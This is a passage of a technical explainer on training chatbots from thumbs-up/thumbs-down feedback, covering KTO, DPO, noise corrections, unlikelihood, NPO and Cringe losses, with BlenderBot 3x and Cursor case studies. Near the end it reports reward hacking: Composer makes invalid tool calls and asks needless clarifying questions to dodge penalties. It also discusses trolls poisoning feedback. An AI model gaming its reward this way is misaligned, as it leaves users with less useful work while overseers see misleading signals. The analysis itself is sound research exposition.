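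The method then compares r with a reference point, z₀, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference model overall. In theory, z₀ is the KL divergence between the two. Calculating it properly would require the model to write many new responses, which is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues use a shortcut. Within each small batch, they match every prompt with the response to a different prompt, average r over these mismatched pairs, and use zero if the average is negative. For example, if the mismatched pairs in a batch of four give r values of 0.5, −0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, z₀ is 0.3. They use mismatched pairs because the rated responses are often unusually good or bad and would give extreme values.

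The next step turns the difference between r and z₀ into a value, v:

- v = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) if the user liked the response
- v = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the user flagged it

As before, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. β controls how quickly v levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights for desirable and undesirable responses. The loss for each example is λ − v, where λ is the weight for that example's label, and training minimizes the average loss.

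Suppose a user flags the wrong bridge date, β is 0.1 and λ_U is 1. At the start, r and z₀ are both zero, so v and the loss are both 0.5. If training lowers r to −10 while z₀ stays at zero, v rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.27. The response as a whole is then about 22,000 times less likely, but r is a sum over all the tokens, so each token in a 100-token response has to become only about 10% less likely.

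If the model makes a liked response more likely by producing similar text after every prompt, the reference point z₀ rises along with r, so v hardly changes. To raise v, the model has to learn what makes the response suit that particular prompt. This safeguard is weaker for flags, because z₀ can't fall below zero when the model makes a whole style of text less likely.

### What KTO takes from prospect theory

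Kahneman and Tversky studied how people choose between gambles. According to their prospect theory, people judge an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, and each extra dollar matters less the further the outcome is from that point. People also weigh losses more heavily than gains, by a factor of 2.25 for the median person in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 data.

KTO borrows prospect theory's reference point and an S-shaped curve that flattens in both directions. Ethayarajh and colleagues used σ because the theory's original curve made training numerically unstable. They left out the theory's account of how people misjudge probabilities. By default they also leave out loss aversion, since λ_D and λ_U are both 1. Prospect theory gives extra weight to outcomes below the reference point, whereas the weight in KTO depends only on whether the user liked or flagged the response.

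Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that people almost certainly judge text differently from money, so the theory that inspired the formula isn't evidence that the formula captures what users feel when they click. But the shape of the curve matters. When they replaced it with a straight line, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 6.1.

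### Setting the class weights

Users rarely give equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. To stop the larger group from dominating, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

1 ≤ (λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) ≤ 1.5

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With 2,000 thumbs-up, 8,000 thumbs-down and λ_U set to 1, λ_D should be between 4 and 6. At 4, the two groups have equal total weight. At 6, the likes have a total weight of 12,000 and the flags 8,000.

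This range comes from trial and error. Ethayarajh and colleagues unbalanced data from three of their datasets and found that a ratio of 4 to 3 worked best, which would make λ_D about 5.3 here. On a fourth dataset, equal weight worked best. They suggest going below the range for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters more than producing good ones.

The weights also affect how much damage trolls can do. If λ_D is 5, one false thumbs-up has as much influence as five false thumbs-downs, other things being equal. A limit on each account's contribution should therefore count ratings by weight.

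### KTO compared with DPO

DPO, the method for paired preferences, uses the same r but needs a better response, y_w, and a worse one, y_l, to the same prompt. Its loss is

−log σ( β · [r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)] )

A lone flag supplies y_l but not y_w.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO mostly on preference pairs, splitting each pair into one good and one bad example. On Llama models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did about as well as DPO when both followed fine-tuning on good answers. Without that fine-tuning, KTO did better, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. On the Pythia models, an older family, KTO and DPO did not differ significantly.

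They also trained Mistral-7B on one dataset, once with KTO and once with DPO, and had GPT-4 compare each version's answers with answers from the dataset. The KTO version won 65.2% of the comparisons and the DPO version 60.0%, with margins of error of almost four points each. Human judges saw a larger gap, 72.9% to 62.1%, on 214 prompts. When the researchers kept only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data, KTO still won 63.1% of GPT-4's comparisons.

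With another 7-billion-parameter model, KTO scored higher than DPO on a test of school mathematics (53.5 to 40.0) but lower on a multilingual question-answering test (31.2 to 36.5). In the experiment most relevant to thumbs data, the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and raised λ_D to 13.33, and KTO still did better than DPO trained on the complete pairs. This shows that KTO can work with many more flags than likes, but not how well it works with real users, who choose what to rate and are often wrong.

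Researchers have since applied KTO to other problems. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) applies it to teaching models to use software tools. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to models that don't write one token after another.

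Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), a rival to KTO, sets the reference point halfway between the average r of the good examples and that of the bad ones. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that BCO did slightly better than KTO on all five of their writing tasks. KTO is a reasonable starting point for thumbs data, but it may not be the best method.

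### Whether KTO tolerates false labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO copes well with noisy feedback because it mostly ignores labels that strongly contradict the model. The argument rests on how hard each example pushes the response's log probability up or down. For KTO, the size of this push is

λ · β · s(1 − s), where s = σ(β(r − z₀))

The scaled margin, β(r − z₀), measures how far training has moved the model toward a response, relative to the reference point. As it rises from 0 to 3, s rises from 0.5 to about 0.953, and s(1 − s) falls from 0.25 to about 0.045. DPO's factor is σ(−margin), where the margin is β times the difference between the two values of r. In this table, a negative margin means the model disagrees with the label.

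| Scaled margin in the label's favour | KTO factor | DPO factor |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.045 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.047 |

DPO gives the most weight to the labels least consistent with the model's preferences, so a few false labels can have a large effect. KTO gives a label with a margin of −3 only 18% of the weight it would have at a margin of zero, which is useful if the label is false.

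But KTO reduces the weight of a false label only when its margin is far from zero, and every label starts at zero because the margin measures how much training has changed the model, not how confident the model is. Even if a chatbot gives the right bridge date 99% of the time, a false flag on that answer gets full weight at first. The weight falls only after other labels have changed the model. An attacker who picks an obscure subject may face few other labels, and Hillel and colleagues designed their poisoning attack to work near zero margin, where labels get the most weight.

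Muting also affects correct labels on hard cases. If many users have liked a fluent answer with the wrong date, its scaled margin may reach 3. If an engineer then correctly flags the answer, that flag has only 18% of the usual influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest a lower β and longer training. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the scaled margin from 3 to 0.3 for the same r and z₀, which raises the factor to 0.24. The engineer's flag then has nearly full weight relative to other labels, but so does every false label that KTO had been muting.

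A more basic limitation is that KTO behaves like a weighted majority vote. Because s(1 − s) is the same at 3 and −3, a like and a flag on the same response always get the same factor. If six users like a response and four flag it, and the class weights are equal, training raises its probability at any margin. Saturation slows the increase but doesn't reverse it.

In DPO, by contrast, dissenting labels gain weight as the margin grows. If 60% of people prefer the first of two responses, the margin therefore stops growing at log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when preferences contradict each other and the class weights are equal, the optimal model under KTO always gives the response that the majority prefers. Under DPO, the optimal model can still favour the minority's choice if the reference model strongly favoured it.

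The KTO paper presents following the majority as an advantage, which it is when the majority is right. If 51% of the labels on some subject are false, the best model under KTO always gives the wrong response, while DPO's margin favors the wrong response by only 0.04. Training usually stops well before either method reaches its best possible model, so the difference would be smaller in practice.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains when majority-like behaviour is enough. A loss is symmetric if the loss on a label and the loss on its opposite always add to the same number. With such a loss, randomly flipping labels doesn't change which model scores best, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. KTO's loss is symmetric if z₀ stays fixed and the class weights are equal.

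Nishimori and colleagues show that the result holds for preference pairs even when one kind of error is more common than the other, because randomly swapping the order of the two responses evens out the errors. This can't be done with a single thumbs rating, which has no second response to swap. That matters because thumbs errors are very uneven. In the BlenderBot 3 audit, about half of the flags were wrong, but only a tenth of the likes were.

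### When half the flags are wrong

In the earlier example of 2,000 likes and 8,000 flags, suppose 10% of the likes and 50% of the flags are wrong. Near zero margin, all examples have the same factor, so the developer can estimate the direction of training by adding up the weighted labels.

| | Good responses | Bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1,800 | 200 |
| Flags | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Net push with λ_D = 1 | −2,200 | −3,800 |
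| Net push with λ_D = 4 | +3,200 | −3,200 |
| Net push with λ_D = 6 | +6,800 | −2,800 |

With equal weights, training pushes against good responses as well as bad ones. Probabilities must add up to 1, so some of the probability that bad responses lose may go to good ones, but some may go to kinds of text that nobody has rated. The push on good responses becomes positive only when λ_D is above about 2.2. The recommended weights of 4 to 6 are therefore high enough, though they are meant to balance the classes, not to deal with errors. Lowering λ_D to suppress toxic output, as Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest, is risky when many flags are false.

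These totals combine all good responses, so they can hide a problem with one subject. Suppose trolls give 100 false flags to good answers about a certain politician, and honest users give those answers ten likes. With a λ_D of 5, the likes push the chatbot toward those answers with a weight of 50, while the flags push it away with a weight of 100. The chatbot then learns to avoid good answers on that subject, even though the overall totals still look fine. Raising λ_D above 10 would reverse this, but it would also more than double the influence of every false like in the data.

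Ma and colleagues show what can happen when the "bad" examples include many good ones. They trained models to write like a particular person, using that person's text as good examples and other people's text as bad ones. Much of the other people's text was perfectly good, so training against it also suppressed skills that everyone needed. On all five tasks, Mistral-7B trained with KTO produced text that shared fewer words with the person's real writing than Mistral-7B fine-tuned on that person's text alone. On reviews, the overlap scores were 0.298 for KTO and 0.319 for fine-tuning.

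Nobody had flagged anything in that study, so it is only an indirect test. But it suggests that, with thumbs data, it would be useful to compare KTO with a copy of the chatbot fine-tuned on only the liked responses. If KTO can't do better than that copy, the flags are probably doing more harm than good.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If an audit has measured how often users are wrong, the developer can adjust the loss. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) worked out how to do this for classifiers when the two kinds of error have different rates. Let a be the share of ratings on good responses that are thumbs-down, and b the share of ratings on bad responses that are thumbs-up. ℓ_good is the loss if the response counts as good, and ℓ_bad is the loss if it counts as bad. The corrected losses are

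- for a like: [(1 − b) · ℓ_good − a · ℓ_bad] / (1 − a − b)
- for a flag: [(1 − a) · ℓ_bad − b · ℓ_good] / (1 − a − b)

On average, the false labels cancel out and the total equals the loss on correct labels. In KTO with z₀ fixed, ℓ_bad is simply 1 − ℓ_good, so the whole correction reduces to a choice of class weights:

λ_D / λ_U = (1 + a − b) / (1 − a + b)

In the example, a is 4,000/5,800, or 69%, and b is 200/4,200, or 5%. The formula gives a λ_D of about 4.6, which is inside the recommended range. For the BlenderBot 3 audit, where a was 37% and b was 16%, it gives about 1.5. With that audit's numbers of likes and flags, the ratio of weighted likes to flags would be about 1.4, also inside the range. This happens because the corrected ratio of total weights is exactly 1 when users rate equal numbers of truly good and truly bad responses, and it rises as the share of good responses grows.

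A developer who follows the recommended weights may therefore already have made most of this correction. But the correction is right only on average, and chance errors grow as its denominator, 1 − a − b, shrinks. In the example, the denominator is only 0.26. If a and b add up to 1, good and bad responses get likes and flags at the same rates, so no correction can tell them apart. The method also assumes that users are equally likely to misjudge every good response, which isn't true if trolls target one politician. The developer could estimate a and b for each subject, but would need a much larger audit.

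Ma and colleagues use a related correction that needs only α, the share of good examples in the "bad" set. The corrected loss on bad examples is

max(0, L_bad − α · L_good→bad) / (1 − α)

L_bad is the average loss on the "bad" set, and L_good→bad is the average loss the known good examples would have in that set. With this correction, the score on reviews rose to 0.353. An audit of flags could supply α, which was about 0.49 for BlenderBot 3. But the method assumes that wrongly flagged responses resemble liked ones, and Ma and colleagues built it on BCO's loss, not KTO's.

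### Corrections for preference pairs

Most research on noisy labels in this area uses DPO. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted the same idea to pairs. If ε is the chance that a label is reversed, their loss is

[(1 − ε) · L(pair as labelled) − ε · L(pair reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

They prove an upper limit on the trained model's error that is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. At a flip rate of 40%, the developer would need 25 times as many pairs as with clean labels to get the same guarantee. An earlier method, conservative DPO, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. This makes the model less confident, but even with unlimited data it doesn't reproduce the result of training on clean labels.

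Developers seldom know ε unless they flip labels on purpose to protect annotators' privacy. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) reports that robust DPO did better than ordinary DPO in that situation. When ε is unknown, Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation. For ordinary annotation, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most error rates between 5% and 20%, and *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) notes that they can exceed 20%. The flags in the BlenderBot 3 audit had a far higher error rate.

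The evidence for these corrections is mixed. Chowdhury and colleagues found that robust DPO performed better than ordinary and conservative DPO when they flipped labels on film reviews and on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers. But *ROPO* (2024) reports that neither correction helped consistently. Its method alternates between training and reducing the noise in the data, and needs no estimate of the error rate. With 20% of labels flipped, the method's win rate fell by at most 2.4%, while DPO's fell by 14.4%. Training DPO for more passes over the noisy data generally made it worse.

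Another option is to give uncertain pairs less weight. *TUR-DPO* (2026) compares a method of this kind with DPO on mathematics problems, with random flips:

| Labels flipped | DPO win rate | TUR-DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| 10% | 56.2% | 60.9% |
| 20% | 47.6% | 55.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 51.3% |

Both methods get worse, but the gap between them grows from 4.1 to 9.2 percentage points. Random flips are easier to handle than systematic ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests both random flips and flips that favour shorter answers, and reports that giving less weight to fragile pairs did better than several noise-robust methods in both cases.

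*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes simulations in which the chance of a label being flipped depended on the features of the responses. Its weighting method had the lowest error overall, but when the flip rate reached 40%, no method learned the right direction. In other simulations, two rival methods flagged nearly every flipped label, but between 63% and 82% of the labels they flagged were correct. When tuned on clean data, the weighting method therefore mostly reduced the weight of suspect labels instead of reversing them, which fits the earlier advice not to reverse the clicks of suspected trolls.

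### Trust weights for KTO

A developer can easily add weights to KTO by multiplying each example's loss by a number that reflects how much to trust its label. The developer could use RE-PO's weights, which are c for the label and 1 − c for its opposite, where c is the estimated probability that the label is right. With KTO's loss, the two terms partly cancel, leaving a net weight of 2c − 1. A label that is 90% likely to be right gets a weight of 0.8, and one that is 50% likely to be right gets zero.

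This works only if the estimates differ from flag to flag. A developer who gave every BlenderBot 3 flag the audit's average of 51% would weight them all at 0.02 and lose nearly all the information in them. The developer has to base each estimate on the user's record, the stated reason or a comparison with a trusted set.

*InitGen* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a weighted version of KTO that the phone maker OPPO uses. When people open OPPO's assistant, it suggests up to three questions they might ask. A small model writes five suggestions at a time, and other software picks which to show. The team labels the whole set good if the user clicks any of them and bad otherwise. Each set's weight is the square root of the product of two numbers.

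The first number reduces the influence of groups of users who click a lot. It is σ(average click rate − group's click rate) + 0.5, with the rates in per cent, so a group that clicks on 2% of suggestions when the average is 1% gets 0.77. The second number is higher when the ranking software gave the displayed suggestions high scores. Shi and colleagues treat high scores as a sign that the feedback is reliable.

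In separate A/B tests, adding the first number raised the click rate by 5.7%, and adding the second raised it by a further 19.6%. Most of the first gain came from people who had seldom clicked before. These are large effects from simple weights, but the goal was to get more clicks, and nobody was trying to deceive the system. The second number could entrench the ranking software's mistakes, because it gives less weight to feedback on suggestions the software had scored low.

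There is less direct evidence on how KTO handles false labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue from theory and from ordinary preference data with no deliberately flipped labels. *SeaPO* (2025) reports a small comparison on pairs in which both responses might be correct. KTO improved the model modestly, while DPO's results fluctuated slightly. This supports the idea that KTO is less sensitive to poor pairs, but the labels on these pairs are ambiguous rather than false.

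A developer can run a more relevant test with a trusted set of rated responses. They could flip a tenth, a third and half of the flags at random, train with KTO each time, and compare the results with fine-tuning on the likes alone. They should then repeat the test with all the false flags on one subject, because class weights can compensate for errors spread evenly but not for a local majority of false labels.

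## Turning a thumbs-down into a safe negative update

Even a correct thumbs-down is awkward to train on, because it marks one response as bad without supplying a better one. A chatbot's probabilities for all possible responses add up to 1, so training that makes the bad response less likely also makes other responses more likely.

### Where the probability goes

Suppose a chatbot has only three possible answers to the question about the bridge. It gives the flagged wrong date 60% of the time, a second wrong date 30%, and the right date 10%. The model has a score for each answer. To get the probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results.

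The simplest way to learn from the flag is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse. With a step size of 1, each step lowers the flagged answer's score by 1 − p, where p is that answer's current probability. It raises the score of each other answer by that other answer's current probability.

| | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged wrong date | 60% | 44% | 23% | 1% |
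| Second wrong date | 30% | 44% | 64% | 93% |
| Right date | 10% | 12% | 13% | 5% |

The second wrong date gains the most because it started as the more likely alternative, and every step widens its lead. The right date gains slightly and then falls below its starting probability. If the right date had started at 30% and the second wrong date at 10%, the same four steps would have made the right date 93% likely. A penalty therefore works well if the chatbot's most likely alternative is already a good answer.

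Ordinary training on the right date is much more efficient here. One step of the same size would raise its probability from 10% to 31%, and a second to 56%.

A real chatbot has a vast number of possible responses, and their scores depend on shared parameters. Penalising one response can therefore change the answers to other questions, and the probability it loses can move to a response much worse than a second wrong date.

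### Penalties that fade

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, studied this problem in unlearning, where a developer tries to make a model forget particular training documents. With gradient ascent alone, the model's performance on other material soon fell to zero and it wrote gibberish. They attribute this to gradient ascent pushing hardest against text that the model has already stopped producing, since 1 − p approaches 1 as p approaches zero.

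Unlikelihood training, an older method, avoids this by using a different loss for each token in a bad response:

loss = −log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of the bad token. The push on the token's score is now p instead of 1 − p, so it shrinks as the token becomes less likely. When p is 1%, the push is 0.01, compared with 0.99 under gradient ascent. If each date in the example is a single token, four steps of unlikelihood training leave the flagged date at 13%, the second wrong date at 75% and the right date at 11%. The right date no longer becomes less likely, but the second wrong date still gains nearly all of the probability that the flagged date loses.

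Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, takes the DPO loss and leaves out the preferred response:

loss = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · r)

Here r is the same log ratio as in KTO. The push equals gradient ascent's push multiplied by 2σ(βr), which is 1 at the start, when r is zero. With β at 0.1, the multiplier falls to 0.54 when r reaches −10 and to 0.09 when r reaches −30. In a 100-token response, an r of −30 means that each token has become about 26% less likely on average. KTO's push on a flagged response shrinks in a similar way.

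A very small β removes this protection and turns NPO back into gradient ascent, which can always lower its loss further by making the bad response less likely. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) points out that for any larger β, the NPO loss has a lower limit.

Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. They also tested NPO on a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors. Earlier methods struggled to make a model forget 10% of the data, while NPO-based methods achieved reasonable results with 50% or more. The best results came from combining NPO with ordinary training on the material the model should keep.

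*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes that NPO doesn't require the developer to specify what the model should answer instead. This is convenient for unlearning, where a vague answer may be acceptable, but a chatbot still has to answer the question about the bridge.

Trolls also affect these losses differently. Suppose the chatbot gives the right date 99% of the time and a troll flags that answer. Unlikelihood pushes against the date with a strength of 0.99, while NPO starts at 0.01. A strong push helps when the model is confidently wrong, but it does more damage when someone wrongly flags a confident, correct answer. A developer who uses unlikelihood therefore needs more reliable flags.

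### How the Cringe loss picks an alternative

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, describe a method that chooses something for the probability to move to. It uses ordinary training for good responses. For each token in a bad response, it does the following:

1. Run the model on the conversation and the response so far, to get a score for every possible next token.
2. Set aside the token from the bad response and keep the k highest-scoring others.
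3. Choose one of these at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen.
4. Calculate the loss from the bad token's score, s_bad, and the chosen alternative's score, s_alt:

   loss = log(1 + e^(s_bad − s_alt))

Training lowers the bad token's score and raises the alternative's, both with strength σ(s_bad − s_alt). If the wrong year scores 3 and the alternative scores 2, the loss is 1.31 and the strength is 0.73. Once the wrong year scores four points below the alternative, the strength is only 0.02. The developer multiplies the loss on bad responses by a weight, α, before adding it to the loss on good ones.

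Moving probability to words the model already rates as plausible helps keep its text fluent, but those words may be false. In the three-answer example, the method would pick the second wrong date as the alternative three times out of four. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a model good enough to suggest reasonable alternatives. They also assume honest labels and warn that feedback from real users may need cleaning because of trolls.

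Another weakness is that the loss applies to every token. If the flagged answer is "The bridge opened in" followed by the wrong year, training also lowers the probability of the first four words, which were fine. Good responses that contain the same words counteract this, so it is important to train on them too.

Adolphs and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter chatbot to reply safely to toxic comments from Wikipedia. The share of safe replies rose from 59.4% to 86.7% with unlikelihood training and to 94.5% with the Cringe loss. After training, the chatbot's replies in ordinary conversations also shared slightly more words with human replies, so it hadn't become safe by giving the same bland reply to everything.

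They then had the trained chatbot write new replies, used a classifier to label them, and trained again. This raised the share of safe replies to 99.9%. A second round is useful because it can catch bad responses that became more likely in the first. If the chatbot has switched from one wrong date to another, the developer can penalise the second one, provided the classifier recognises the mistake. The 99.9% figure is probably somewhat too high, since the same classifier labelled the new replies and scored the final test. However, the method also performed well when scored by a separate safety tool.

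The choice of loss mattered less when the feedback was more general. Adolphs and colleagues trained BlenderBot 2 on crowdworkers' good-or-bad labels and measured how many words its replies shared with good human ones. The score was 14.9 before training, 17.5 with unlikelihood and 17.8 with the Cringe loss. On topics absent from the training data, unlikelihood scored 18.5 and the Cringe loss 18.4. A second round of Cringe training lowered the Cringe score on those topics to 17.8, and the researchers suggest it may have overfitted to the training topics.

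### When the better answer also becomes less likely

DPO can lower the probability of a rejected response without shifting that probability to the preferred one, because its loss depends on how the preferred response has changed relative to the rejected one. Suppose both start at 40%, and training reduces the preferred response to 20% and the rejected one to 2%. The preferred response is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss has fallen. But the total probability of all other responses has risen from 20% to 78%.

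Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that the probability can move to responses with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it less safe. The problem tends to arise when the preferred and rejected responses are similar. To find such pairs, the researchers scored each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses were. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the loss of safety.

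This matters for flags because a corrected answer may differ from the flagged one by a single date. Such a pair shows exactly what was wrong, but the two answers are almost identical, so it seems safer to train on the corrected answer as an ordinary good example. A developer who does use pairs should check that the corrected answer has become more likely, in addition to checking the gap between the two.

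### What penalties added in BlenderBot 3x

Xu and colleagues used the Cringe loss to train BlenderBot 3x, the successor to BlenderBot 3. Their comparison of users' clicks with a reward model's labels was part of a larger set of experiments on the 3-billion-parameter version. The first score below is the share of the chatbot's replies that their reward model classified as good, and the second is again the word overlap with good replies.

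| Training added | Reward-model score | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| All the bot's logged messages, without ratings | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Reward model's thumbs-up only | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| Reward model's thumbs-up and thumbs-down | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, with a second round | 94.5% | 17.76 |

(The text of the paper gives 90.4% for the second round, which contradicts its own table.)

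On the first measure, training on the responses that the reward model rated highly raised the score by seven percentage points, and penalizing the ones it rated poorly added only another 0.1. A developer who relied on this score might reasonably leave out the negative examples, since they are the riskier part of the training.

The second measure suggests the opposite. Training on liked responses alone raised the overlap by only 0.12 points over the baseline, while adding the disliked ones raised it by another 0.84. Xu and colleagues give one result for each method, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

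The same reward model labelled the training data and scored the chatbots, so a chatbot that had learned to copy the reward model's mistakes would score well. The word-overlap measure doesn't have this problem, because people chose the replies used for comparison. Training on users' own clicks raised the reward-model score, but on word overlap it did worse than treating every message in the logs as good.

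The second round reversed the pattern seen with the penalties, adding 4.1 percentage points to the reward-model score but only 0.28 points to the overlap. So some of the apparent gain may come from fitting the reward model more closely, although human judges later preferred a full-size model trained in several such rounds.

### Giving the chatbot something safe to say

The clearest evidence that an alternative to penalties is needed comes from safety experiments by Xu and colleagues. They divided conversations from the deployment into four groups, from ordinary to most hostile, and used a safety classifier to check the chatbot's new replies.

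| Training | Reward-model score | Word overlap | Safe replies, ordinary conversations | Safe replies, most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.3% | 16.52 | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| Reward model's thumbs | 90.4% | 17.48 | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| Thumbs, with penalties for unsafe replies | 71.3% | 12.27 | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| Thumbs, with one fixed safe reply | 39.7% | 13.82 | 100% | 99.4% |
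| Thumbs, with topic-specific safe replies | 87.7% | 15.59 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Thumbs, with topic-specific safe replies and penalties for using them needlessly | 90.4% | 17.18 | 100% | 99.6% |

Training on the reward model's thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels made the chatbot slightly less safe in the most hostile conversations, even though safety was part of what the reward model had learned to measure. Xu and colleagues suggest this happened because the reward model also measured many other things, and because some of the responses it rated highly may still have been unsafe.

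Penalising unsafe replies raised the share of safe replies by five percentage points, but only back to about the baseline. It also lowered the reward-model score by 19 points. The chatbot often wrote incoherent messages, probably because it had few examples of what to say about sensitive subjects.

Next, the researchers replaced each unsafe reply with a fixed message that called the subject sensitive and suggested changing it. This almost eliminated unsafe replies, but the reward-model score fell to 39.7% because the chatbot used the message far too often. With so many identical examples, the chatbot could learn the message without learning when to use it.

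They then took a name or subject from the latest message and put it into one of several templates. This connected the safe reply to the conversation and restored most of the reward-model score, though the chatbot still used such replies too often. Finally, they used the Cringe loss to penalise these replies in safe conversations. That brought the reward-model score back to 90.4% and kept 99.6% of replies safe in the most hostile conversations.

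The Cringe loss was therefore much more useful against unnecessary safe replies than against unsafe ones. This is probably because the chatbot already had plenty of good replies to shift probability to in an ordinary conversation, but first had to learn a good reply in a hostile one.

When the researchers added penalties for unsafe replies to this last version, safety in the most hostile conversations rose 0.2 points to 99.8%, the overlap rose to 17.35 and the reward-model score fell to 88.8%. All the safety percentages are multiples of 0.2, which would fit 500 test conversations per group. If so, the safety gain came from a single reply.

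The high safety scores don't mean the chatbot handled abuse well. A reply can easily pass a safety check by changing the subject, but it may not help someone who raised a sensitive topic for a good reason. The same classifier was used to pick out unsafe messages for training and in the test, so any kind of abuse it couldn't recognise would have been missed in both.

### Replacing the flagged answer

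A template can replace many unsafe replies, but a wrong date needs its own correction. A trusted reviewer can look up when the bridge opened and write the right answer, and the developer can then train on it as a good example. In the three-answer example, two training steps on the right date brought its probability to 56%. Penalizing the flagged date and then taking one step on the right date would have brought it to only 34%.

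Writing corrections takes longer than judging answers. Xu and colleagues didn't train on users' written comments, but they point to earlier work by Weiyan Shi and colleagues (2022) that did. A separate model learned from feedback how to rewrite bad replies, and the chatbot trained on the rewritten versions. Such a model can produce far more corrections than reviewers could write, but it may replace one false date with another. For factual errors, a person should check the rewritten reply before the chatbot trains on it.

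If a troll's comment gives a false date and a rewriting model follows it, that single complaint becomes a fluent training example with the wrong date. The developer can reduce this risk by having the model check the date against a reliable source.

Honest complaints can also lead to worse training data, as happened with some of the answers GPT-4o-mini rewrote, so a reviewer should check that the new answer still fits the original request.

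Sometimes the reviewer will find that the chatbot wasn't at fault. If it accurately repeated a false date from a web page, a penalty would train it to rely less on the pages it retrieves. The developer should fix the search or block the page instead.

### Rejected suggestions in Cursor

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains models on rejections very quickly. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing.

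If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The developer could raise this threshold to 40% by using rewards of 0.6 for acceptance and −0.4 for rejection. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to further suggestions.

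The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that 28% is relative to the old rate, the number of accepted suggestions per request stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). In that case, nearly all of the reduction came from suggestions that people would have rejected.

The penalties work well here partly because the model can always show nothing, which does little harm. A chatbot has no equivalent, because someone who asks a question expects a reply. It can say it isn't sure or ask for more details, but users may flag those replies too. Rejections are also much more common than flags, since the Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day and users react to suggestions as part of their normal work.

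Cursor has to keep collecting new reactions because this kind of reinforcement learning requires suggestions from the model currently being trained. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The company later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release an improved version as often as every five hours, after automated tests. In an A/B test, users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model's edits were 2.3% more likely to stay in the code.

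Composer also learned two ways of avoiding penalties. One was to make invalid calls to other software when it was likely to fail at a task. Composer has to make these calls in a precise format to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so they never led to a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples.

In the second case, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions were useful, but the reward never favoured going back to editing. Cursor noticed the change while monitoring the model and adjusted the reward before the problem became severe.

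A chatbot trained on flags could develop similar habits. If users mostly flag wrong dates, it could learn to leave dates out, and it would get fewer flags even though its answers had become less useful. The developer should therefore track how often the chatbot answers, asks a question or declines, as well as how often users flag it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when users are real people trying to get work done. This argument is weaker for a chatbot whose users may enjoy flattery. Neither of Cursor's posts describes a defence against people who reject good suggestions on purpose, and reviewers have little time to find them in a five-hour cycle.

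### Penalties that hide a fault

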